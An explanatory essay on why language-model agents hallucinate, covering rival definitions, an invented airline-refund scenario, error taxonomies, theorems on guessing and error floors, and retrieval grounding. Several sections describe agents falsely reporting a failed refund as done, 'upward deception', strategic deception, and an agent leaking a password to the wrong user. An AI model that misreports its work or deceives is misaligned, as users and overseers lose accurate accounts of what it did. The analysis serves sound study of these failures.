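# Why hallucination persists in interactive language-model agents, and how to test attempts to reduce it

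## What counts as a hallucination in an agent

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. The continuation usually reads well, but it is sometimes wrong. It may describe a court case that never took place or cite a paper nobody wrote. Researchers call such output hallucination. The word entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation with no relation to the source sentence. Researchers have since applied it to summaries, answers to factual questions, descriptions of images and, most recently, the behavior of software agents.

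An agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons, acts and reads the result. It acts by sending a message to a person or calling a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system. Its trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations on one task. An agent hallucinates when it presents as fact a plausible statement or action parameter (a value it fills into a tool call) that is false or unsupported by the evidence it has. A statement is grounded when an identifiable source, tool result or user message supports it. Many researchers define hallucination differently.

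### The agent loop

The loop in common use goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced it as a prompting method. At step *t* the model chooses its next action from a context containing all observations and actions so far, *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. *ReAct* added a new kind of action, in which the model writes free text called a "thought". A thought is added to the context but changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. A search or a booking call goes to an outside system, and the result becomes the next observation.

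The agent works from a partial record of the world. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this formally. The environment has a true state, and the agent observes only part of it and acts on a "belief state" that it updates at every step. One of the paper's examples is a command to turn off the lights. The lights go off nine times in ten, but the tenth time a network fault or system error leaves them on. An agent that assumes the command worked will be wrong that tenth time, and so will everything it later writes about the lights.

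### A refund that was not due

Take an airline's support agent. The case, its rules and its numbers are invented. Under the airline's policy document, a delay of five hours or more earns a refund, and a delay of between two and five hours earns travel credit. A passenger writes that her Friday flight now leaves four hours late, that she no longer wants to go, and that she would like her money back. She should get $240 in credit. The agent tells her that a refund of $240 is due. It can go wrong in several places on the way there and afterwards:

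1. It misreads the request. Its first thought describes a customer who is cancelling by choice.
2. It searches for the wrong thing. The query "cancelled flight refund" brings back a real clause, which promises a full refund and has no bearing on delays.
3. It misreports the policy. The delay clause is in the context, and the agent writes that any delay over two hours earns a refund.
4. It invents a booking number. The refund tool needs one, the passenger never gave one, and the agent fills in K7TQ2M, which has the right shape.
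5. It reports success after a failure. The tool returns an error, and the agent writes that the money is on its way.

The misreported policy, the made-up number and the false report of success are hallucinations. The bad search becomes one only when the agent asserts something based on it, for instance that the cancellation clause covers her flight.

The setting follows *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which the agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a hidden database. Another language model plays the customer, who cannot see the tool calls. As a result, the passenger cannot see the invented booking number or the error message, though she could look up the delay policy herself.

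A tribunal has already ruled on a chatbot's false statement of refund policy. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and later won $650.88 in damages in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The case is evidence about who pays for a false statement, but it isn't evidence about language models, because the airline never disclosed what kind of program the chatbot was.

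### Rival definitions

Under older definitions, used in work on summarization, a statement in a summary is a hallucination if the source document does not support it, even if the statement is true. That test could not be applied once people began asking models open questions without a source document, and many researchers started using the word for any fluent statement that is false about the world.

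Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that this second usage was a mistake. They count an output as a hallucination when it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and they call the separate question of whether it is true "factuality". Suppose a model whose training data stops in September 2023 is asked where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers Tokyo. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't count it as a hallucination. A model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less but knows no more than before, whereas a model given new documents knows more. They keep the two terms separate because a single score would not distinguish these improvements. The drawback is that outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. *HalluLens* works around this by assuming that most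 advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things that do not exist.

The airline agent's sentence "a four-hour delay entitles you to a refund" changes its status with the definition. The circumstances below are again invented.

| Circumstances | False about the world? | Unsupported by the given context? | Inconsistent with training data? | Mismatch with a reference world (here, the policy now in force)? |
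|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline tightened its rule last week. The agent has the old document, which allows refunds after three hours, and reports it faithfully. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The agent has the current document, ignores it, and repeats an old rule that its training data contained. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The airline has just loosened its rule, so four hours is now enough. The agent finds no document and guesses. Its training data had nothing on this airline. | No | Yes | Yes | No |

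(Bang and colleagues would still count the agent that ignores the current document, because it contradicts its input.)

The last column comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), who want evaluators to state their assumptions instead of arguing over the word. An evaluator specifies a reference world *W*, which consists of the possible states, the possible histories, and the rules for which combinations can occur. A view function *V* selects the part of *W* available to the model, and a conflict policy *P* decides which source takes precedence when sources disagree. Together these determine a truth function *T*, which labels each claim true, false or unknown. The evaluator then breaks the output into separate claims, and the output contains a hallucination if and only if *T* labels at least one of them false.

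For the airline, *W* could be the policy in force plus the booking database. *V* could be the messages, retrieved clauses and tool results, and *P* could be a rule that the database overrides anything the agent has written. Suppose the agent writes that a refund is due, that it has issued the refund, and that the money will arrive within five days. The first two claims are false, and the third is unknown if neither the policy nor the database covers timing.

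A summarization researcher would call that promise a hallucination because nothing in the source supports it, but the unified definition does not count claims whose truth is unknown. The evaluator can fix this by declaring the source complete, so that any claim missing from it counts as false, but then an unsupported claim that happens to be true also counts as false. An unfounded promise is among the worst things a support agent can send to a customer, which is a good reason to keep the word "unsupported" in a working definition. The framework is still useful as a checklist. Liu and colleagues ask what it would mean to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", and that question can't be answered without specifying *W*, *V* and *P*.

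Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. Under this definition, an agent that wrongly tells a passenger "I am not sure, but a refund may be due" has not hallucinated, because the passenger has a cue to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought the distinction should be made, but only 4 had made it in their own work.

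Kim and colleagues then divide the confident errors by asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", meaning the model had the knowledge but misapplied it. If none does, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs new information. Trying one more paraphrase can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but not back, so the label depends on which wordings someone tried.

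### Retrieval errors, reasoning slips and deception

Whether a bad search or a faulty inference counts as a hallucination depends a good deal on who labels it. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues hand-labeled the failures in a sample of trajectories from a question-answering test. They attributed 47% of the failures by their agent, which could search Wikipedia, to reasoning errors, 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, and none to hallucination. (The rest were right answers in the wrong form.) When the same model reasoned without tools, they attributed 56% of failures to hallucination. Part of this difference comes from how they labeled the failures. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) count planning, retrieval, reasoning and tool-use errors as hallucinations when they lead to a plausible wrong answer. Under that definition, some of the *ReAct* agent's failures would count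 as hallucinations too.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action more narrowly, as a wrong action that comes from fabricated or misperceived context, such as clicking a button that does not exist. If an agent lands on the wrong page because it does not know the software, that is an error but not a hallucination. The definition also covers actions that are unfaithful to the task instructions. Suppose the airline agent understands that the passenger wants money but books her on another flight. Zhang and colleagues could call that a hallucination, while Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call it an instruction-following error, because the agent had the facts right and ignored the goal.

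Liu and colleagues also want to exclude "incentive errors", in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound sure anyway. Their formal definition cannot exclude them, because its truth function takes only a claim and a world, and a false claim is false whatever process produced it. To exclude these errors, an evaluator would need evidence about what happened inside the model.

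Deception raises the same difficulty more sharply. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define deception by its effect, as output that systematically induces false beliefs. This definition includes hallucination, which they call "behavioral" deception, a side effect of training. "Strategic" deception requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. They stress that the two types differ in which explanation of an output is best supported, and that identical words can fit either one.

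The false report of success is such a case. Lin and colleagues call it an execution hallucination, while *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) uses the label "agentic upward deception" for agents that claim to have completed operations they never performed. For the airline agent, the reasoning just before the message can help distinguish the two. If the agent notes the error there and proposes to reassure the passenger anyway, that suggests deception, whereas recording the refund as paid suggests hallucination. This evidence is imperfect, since written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output. Shi and colleagues suggest also varying the incentives to see whether false reports become more frequent when lying is rewarded.

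### Errors by stage

Lin and colleagues avoid some of these disputes by sorting errors according to where in the loop they arise. They define agent hallucination very broadly, to include any "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfident behavior, and divide it into five types, some with sub-types.

| Type | Sub-type | Example in the survey | Counterpart in the airline case (invented) |
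|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Goal understanding | Recommends a restaurant known for very spicy crayfish for a meal with elders | Takes a complaint about a delay for a voluntary cancellation |
| Reasoning | Intention decomposition | Plans a picnic with a 500-yuan food budget and never adds up the cost | Goes to the refund tool without checking eligibility |
| Reasoning | Planning generation | Picks a lawn because it is open all day, without checking that it allows picnics | Plans a search of the cancellation rules |
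| Execution | Tool selection | Calls a travel-information tool that does not exist | Calls a refund-tracking tool the airline never built |
| Execution | Tool calling | Adds a language setting the tool does not have | Fills in an invented booking number |
| Perception | None | Places a chair to the left of a bookshelf when it stands on the right | Reads the threshold for credit as the threshold for a refund |
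| Memorization | Retrieval | Lists today's meeting among tomorrow's | Recalls a different passenger's delay |
| Memorization | Update | Clears a whole day when told to cancel the morning | Notes the refund as paid after a failed call |
| Communication | None | "Code review" turns into "old review" along a chain of agents | Passes "refund requested" to a second agent as "refund approved" |

This taxonomy helps locate faults, because a builder would repair a misread goal and a made-up parameter in different parts of the system. However, some failures do not fit its categories well. Lin and colleagues define execution hallucinations as claims to have completed something that never happened, but the two sub-types cover choosing a tool and filling in its parameters. An agent that makes a well-formed call, gets an error and announces success matches the definition but neither sub-type. A misread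 policy clause is also hard to place under perception, since the causes they discuss are mostly faulty sensors and weak encoding of images and sound. They also give the number of causes as eighteen in the abstract but seventeen in the conclusion.

### False statements and false actions

A wrong answer does harm when a reader relies on it, as Moffatt did when he bought the tickets, but a reader may also doubt it, check it or ignore it. A wrong tool call can change the airline's database without anyone reading it first, unless a check written by the programmers blocks it, and these checks are incomplete. In *τ-bench*, the tool returns an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile, but it does not check the number of bags to charge for, which the agent must work out from the policy.

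Suppose K7TQ2M is a real booking that belongs to someone else, and the refund tool does not compare names, so the money goes to a stranger. When the agent next looks up K7TQ2M, it finds a refund on record and tells the passenger that her refund has gone through. The tool result is real, but it shows a refund that the agent issued using an invented booking code. A checker that compared the agent's last message with the latest tool result would find nothing wrong, because the error happened several steps earlier. Over a long task, such errors can also build on one another.

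Zhang and colleagues describe a case of this kind from a simulated workplace. An agent had to send several users direct messages about their passwords. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command was malformed and the screen stayed on Mike's conversation. Although the observation showed this, the agent acted as though the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike, a disclosure that, unlike a false answer, could not be corrected afterward.

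Some designs therefore require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The airline policy in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) requires the agent to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before it updates the database. A passenger who reads "refund $240 on booking K7TQ2M" can object that the booking number is wrong if she has her own to compare. The rule doesn't help her check the message the agent sends after the tool call.

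## Why models guess, and whether the error rate has a floor

The airline agent made up a booking number because it needed one and had none. Models do the same with all kinds of facts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude gave the name of a closed-end fund. The expected answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain, but "I don't know" would also have been acceptable.

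Their explanation, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, has two parts. One concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The other concerns the tests that developers use afterwards to judge and choose models. (Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.)

### From judging statements to generating them

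A language model assigns a probability to every text, so anyone can turn it into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if its probability is above some cutoff and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that classifies texts badly in this way must also generate errors.

They take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. They assume that the training text contains no errors at all, which makes the model's job easier than it is in reality. Half the items in the classification test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The cutoff is 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then, for any model,

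generated error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

- The generated error rate is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model, used as a classifier, puts on the wrong side.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. For birthdays it is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
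- *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff. *δ* is the gap between the share of the model's own output that falls in this set and the share of real text that does.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|*E*|, while the same error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generated error rate as to the misclassification rate. Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts, and that texts below the 1/|*E*| cutoff make up 20% of real text. About 20% of the model's output, give or take *δ*, must then also fall below the cutoff. The model gives each valid text below the cutoff a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together these texts make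 up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output, which is very little. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be errors.

In an invented example, real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the training data includes 80 of them. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The model states the 80 birthdays it has learned as often as real text does, and uses the other 20% of its output to guess the remaining 20, spreading its guesses evenly over all 365 dates. Each guess has a probability of 0.2/7,300, just under the cutoff of 1/36,400, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 20 that are true. Those 20 make up a fifth of real text, so the classifier is wrong on a tenth of the test. *δ* is zero because 80% of the model's output and 80% of real text lie above the cutoff. The floor is 2 × 10% − 100/36,400, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 20%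 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

The theorem has to allow for models that never err. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, describe a model that always writes "I don't know". It outputs only that sentence, which is rare in real text, so *δ* is close to 1 and the floor vanishes. A model that reproduced the distribution of real text perfectly would not err either, but learning that distribution would take a prohibitive amount of data.

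Pretraining pushes *δ* toward zero. If 90% of a model's output lay above the cutoff but only 80% of real text did, then slightly scaling down the probabilities above the cutoff would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached even a local optimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. The charts are only indirect evidence about *δ* because they come from multiple-choice questions.

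A second version of the theorem covers answers to questions. It replaces |*V*|/|*E*| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For a birthday this is 2/364, counting "I don't know" as valid. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the ratio is at least 1 and the floor disappears. (For multiple-choice questions without an "I don't know" option, they prove a separate bound.)

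### Facts that appear only once

Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn from enough text. If the training data omits someone's birthday, the model can't infer it from the rest of the data. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate. A singleton is a question answered exactly once in the training data, and the rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Suppose ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is then 2/10.

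We can use the singletons in the data to estimate how often a new example's fact will be missing from it. If we remove one of the ten examples at random, the remaining nine lack its fact only if it was a singleton, which has a 20% chance. A new example from the same source is in nearly the same position, so there is roughly a 20% chance that its fact is missing from the data. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

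For arbitrary facts of this kind, where each question has one correct answer chosen at random, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

The rate is a share of all responses to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That floor leaves out the formula's corrections. With them included and *δ* at zero, the formula gives a floor of 18.9% for a billion training examples, 7.7% for a million, and none for ten thousand.

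The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a learner that memorizes every answer in its data, including singletons, and guesses only where the data has no answer. The theorem therefore does not mean that models get the singletons themselves wrong. The learner's *δ* is zero, and its error rate is at most the singleton rate plus a small term, so nobody could prove a much higher floor. It also says "I don't know" exactly as often as the people who wrote the training text would. Adding such statements to the data doesn't remove the problem, because a faithful imitator abstains when those people would have, not necessarily when it lacks the fact.

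Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This 50% is well below 100%, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found the same positive relationship in larger models fine-tuned on short biographies.

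The singleton rate does not explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors list their papers on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so most titles appear many times, but models still make titles up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their general theorem covers errors caused by poor models as well as by missing facts. A trigram model, for instance, predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only options and both prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

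### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove these errors. Most of the tests they then use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q*, while declining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a blind guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

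Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

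Now suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points. The expected score of answering is *q* − *L*(1 − *q*), which is above zero exactly when *q* is above the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). Below this threshold, the model scores better on average by abstaining. The table shows the results for four penalties and three invented confidence levels.

| Cost of an error, *L* | Threshold, *t* | Expected score at *q* = 60% | At *q* = 80% | At *q* = 95% |
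|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, a misprint for 3.) An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and zero for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question. They report an experiment in which, with the scoring stated, a method for reducing hallucinations raised scores instead of lowering accuracy.

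Suppose that the airline agent scores 1 for a correct refund and −9 for a refund to a stranger. It should then issue the refund only if it is more than 90% sure of the booking number, and the chance that an invented six-character code is correct is far below that. Using the formula requires a usable estimate of *q*, and getting one is a separate problem.

This part of the theory correctly describes what a test rewards. It explains less well why actual models guess, because the proof is about the best strategy for a test-taker, not what any training run produced. The link between the two is that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by test scores. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much of the hallucination rate it explains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for the public, says that evaluations "do not directly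 cause hallucinations".

### Two arguments that errors are unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue from computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot calculate. They treat a model as a program that returns an output for every input, and assume that each input has one correct output, given by a truth function *f*. They say a model hallucinates if it still differs from *f* on at least one input however long it trains.

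The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models, list the questions, and write down every answer. Then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. An invented example with three models:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
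|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth, by construction | no | yes | no |

Each model is wrong in the bold cell. The construction also works for an infinite list if a program can generate it. All current models belong to such a list because their running time is limited. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. A list can also contain just one model, so Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can be right about every possible truth function, whatever its design or training data, and that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

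The proof's weak point is that it defines the truth as whatever the models do not answer, and nothing connects that definition with facts such as birthdays or refund rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination "pervasive", but acknowledges that the proof presumes a truth function defined outside the list of models. Xu and colleagues also give more concrete cases, in which the right answer takes too long to compute. For example, a list of every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ entries, over a trillion when *n* is 40. That limit is real, though a model could say that the list is too long.

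The statistical argument came earlier. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider statements such as who ate which sandwich where last Tuesday, whose truth nobody could work out from other text. They prove that, with 99% probability and under a regularity assumption (roughly, that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true),

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*,

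where *n* is the number of training documents. The *Nature* theorem extends this result to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know", neither of which the earlier version included. *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of the bound: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it does so at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from its data. The second is far more informative. Almost any language model gives every string some positive probability, so almost any model hallucinates sometimes, and what matters to a user is how often. Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

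### Abstention, rarity and calibration

A system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to anything else. Its coverage is too low for it to be useful as a support agent, but it never hallucinates, which refutes the claim that every possible system must.

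Whether this answers the computability argument depends on how one scores a model that doesn't answer. Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any output other than the single correct one, so "I don't know" usually counts as one. In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they restrict the conclusion to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), by contrast, treats silence or refusal as failure to complete the task in an example where the model is asked for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. An agent that declines may have failed at the task, but it has not presented anything false as fact.

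Liu and colleagues point out that abstention can't fix errors that come from a wrong picture of the world. If the airline agent is 99% confident in last year's refund rule, it will state that rule even under the 90% threshold.

A different reply is that even if a model errs on infinitely many questions, it may rarely err in use, because those questions may rarely come up. Suppose that question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the tenth is wrong on infinitely many, yet it errs on average once in 1,024 attempts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any truth function that allows at least one acceptable answer per question, and any fixed distribution of questions, a suitable training method can bring the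 probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. The training answers must all be acceptable, and there must be enough training questions, drawn from the same distribution as the later ones.

The guarantee requires a very large amount of training data. The training method in Suzuki and colleagues' proof memorizes question-answer pairs and returns an empty string for any question it has not stored. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and an alphabet of 27 characters already allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of length twenty. They show that no method can avoid such a requirement without assumptions about language or truth. They use the memorizer to support a theoretical point, not as a practical design. They argue that when hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain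 it. This seems right. Their guarantee also assumes that the distribution of questions stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a user who searches for questions the model gets wrong.

A third reply to the statistical bound is that a finished model need not have a small *δ*. The theorem implies that a model with few errors on unlearnable facts must have a large *δ*, and Kalai and colleagues say that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. In the invented case of the 100 birthdays, if the model writes "I don't know" whenever it would have guessed, its errors disappear. All its output then lies above the cutoff, compared with 80% of real text, so *δ* rises to 0.2 and cancels the floor on the error rate.

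Calibration in this sense differs from ordinary calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and how often a system is right. The revised model could state 100% confidence in each birthday it gives and be right every time, but it no longer resembles the training text, in which nobody writes "I don't know" a fifth of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint, Vempala (2025) said that later training could in principle bring the rate down to zero.

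Miao and Kearns deliberately traded some calibration for less hallucination. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those facts without changing the share of facts seen once. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, and accuracy held steady. The reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations they tested.

### An agent that can look things up

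The singleton theorem applies to a learner that has only its training examples. The passenger's booking number is almost certainly missing from any model's training data, so a model on its own can only guess or abstain. An agent can query the booking database or ask her. The answer then arrives as an observation, so the singleton rate of the training data no longer sets a floor under the error rate. Kalai and Vempala make the related point that consulting a database can help even if it contains only facts from the training data, because it stores them more reliably than a network does.

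Xu and colleagues likewise call their theorem for individual models "inapplicable" to models that draw on external knowledge, since these receive information about the truth from outside their training examples. This may concede too much, because a calculator or a fixed database is itself a program, and combining a model with it makes a larger program to which the same diagonal construction could apply. (They extend the theorem to groups of models in this way, treating each group as a single model.) But a live booking system reports facts as they change, so the agent does not need to have learned the truth function for those facts.

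The singleton theorem also sets no floor for errors that contradict the agent's context. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must misstate a document it has been given, because a system that can check the output against the document can filter out the mistakes. The general theorem does cover such errors when the cause is a poor model. The trigram model's mistakes contradict its own prompt, and the preprint also attributes miscounting the letters in a given word to a poor model. Two of the hallucinations in the refund case, the misreported delay rule and the claim of success after an error message, are errors of this kind. A floor for these would have to come from a weakness in the model, since the facts were in its context.

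The theorems also don't describe a trajectory or show how an error at one step changes the chance of an error at the next. They count a response as an error whether it contains one falsehood or ten, and they give a trivial mistake the same weight as a payment to a stranger. They leave out context that isn't in the prompt, such as what a user meant by an ambiguous question.

The argument about guessing also applies to agents. Kalai and colleagues observe in the preprint that a test that gives no points for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. Their formula leaves out the choice to search, but a simple extension can include it. Suppose a lookup deducts *k* points and always returns the truth, so that answering after it scores 1 − *k*. Answering at once, with confidence *q* and a penalty *L* for errors, has an expected score of *q* − *L*(1 −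 *q*), which equals 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 + *L*). The lookup is therefore better than an immediate answer when *k* < (1 − *q*)(1 + *L*), and better than abstaining when *k* < 1. At 80% confidence and no penalty for errors, the lookup is the best choice only if *k* is below 0.2. With a penalty of 9, it is the best choice whenever *k* is below 1.

Real lookups do not always return the truth. The airline agent's query about cancelled flights returned a genuine clause that did not apply to her delay. Liu and colleagues note that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misread what it finds or fail to resolve a conflict between a document and what it learned in training.

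## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to supply facts that a model has not memorized. A program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. An agent runs the searches itself, as tool calls, so it decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

Grounding answers in retrieved sources removes nearly all the errors on easy questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. An estimated 3% of the test is faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement. The best configuration they tried still had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% on harder questions of their own.

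### From the question to the citation

The airline agent first has to decide whether to answer from memory, use a document already in its context, query the policy database or ask the passenger. The usual failure is to state a specific rule from memory, which is easy to spot in the trajectory because no tool call comes before the claim.

Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions. Some were about things that do not exist, such as an artwork called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", and others were about real but obscure things, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and give wrong answers on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an invented title has no trace in the training data, while an obscure one has just enough to make a guess worth the risk. If so, an agent that searches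 only when a name looks unfamiliar will often skip the search when it most needs one.

Next the agent writes a query. It can copy the passenger's words, rephrase them, or split the request into several searches. If the query contains a false assumption, like the one about a cancelled flight in the refund case, the error is hard to notice from the results because they are real and agree with one another, even though they answer a different question. Comparing the query with the passenger's message reveals the error at once.

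The agent chooses which search results to open. It may open only the top three when the delay clause is in the sixth, or open a travel blog instead of the airline's own rules. The trajectory then shows the right document in the search results but no step that opens it.

After a search, an agent can read either the snippets (the few lines that a search engine displays for each result) or the full text. Fan and colleagues compared SAFE, an older automatic fact-checker that sees only snippets, with their own, which downloads the whole source. In half of the cases where theirs was right about a source's content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had lacked the necessary context. For example, one claim cited a review article on leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) for their effect on a rare decay. The article does discuss that effect, but the snippets showed only that it was a general review, so SAFE rejected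 the claim. An agent that reads only snippets has the same limitation, and it may fill in the missing context with something plausible.

The agent then writes its claim by quoting the passage, paraphrasing it or combining it with others. In doing so, it may drop a condition or add a detail, as the airline agent did with the delay clause. Fan and colleagues give an example from research writing, in which a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time. Nothing in the sentence or the reference looks wrong, so a reader can find the error only by opening the paper.

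Finally, the agent attaches citations. If it cites each sentence as it writes, it can point to the passage it has just used, but if it looks for sources afterwards, it may attach a page that merely covers the same topic. Reference failures are easier to catch than content failures. A program can block invented titles and case names by rejecting any citation to a document the agent never retrieved. The same program would accept a real policy document cited for a rule it does not contain. To find that kind of content failure, a person or another system has to read the document.

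### Errors with and without the evidence

Builders can group these failures by whether the agent ended up with the evidence it needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it finds the evidence for 85% of questions and misuses it in 10% of those cases. For the other 15% it guesses, and 60% of the guesses are wrong. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly is

0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.085 + 0.090 = 17.5%.

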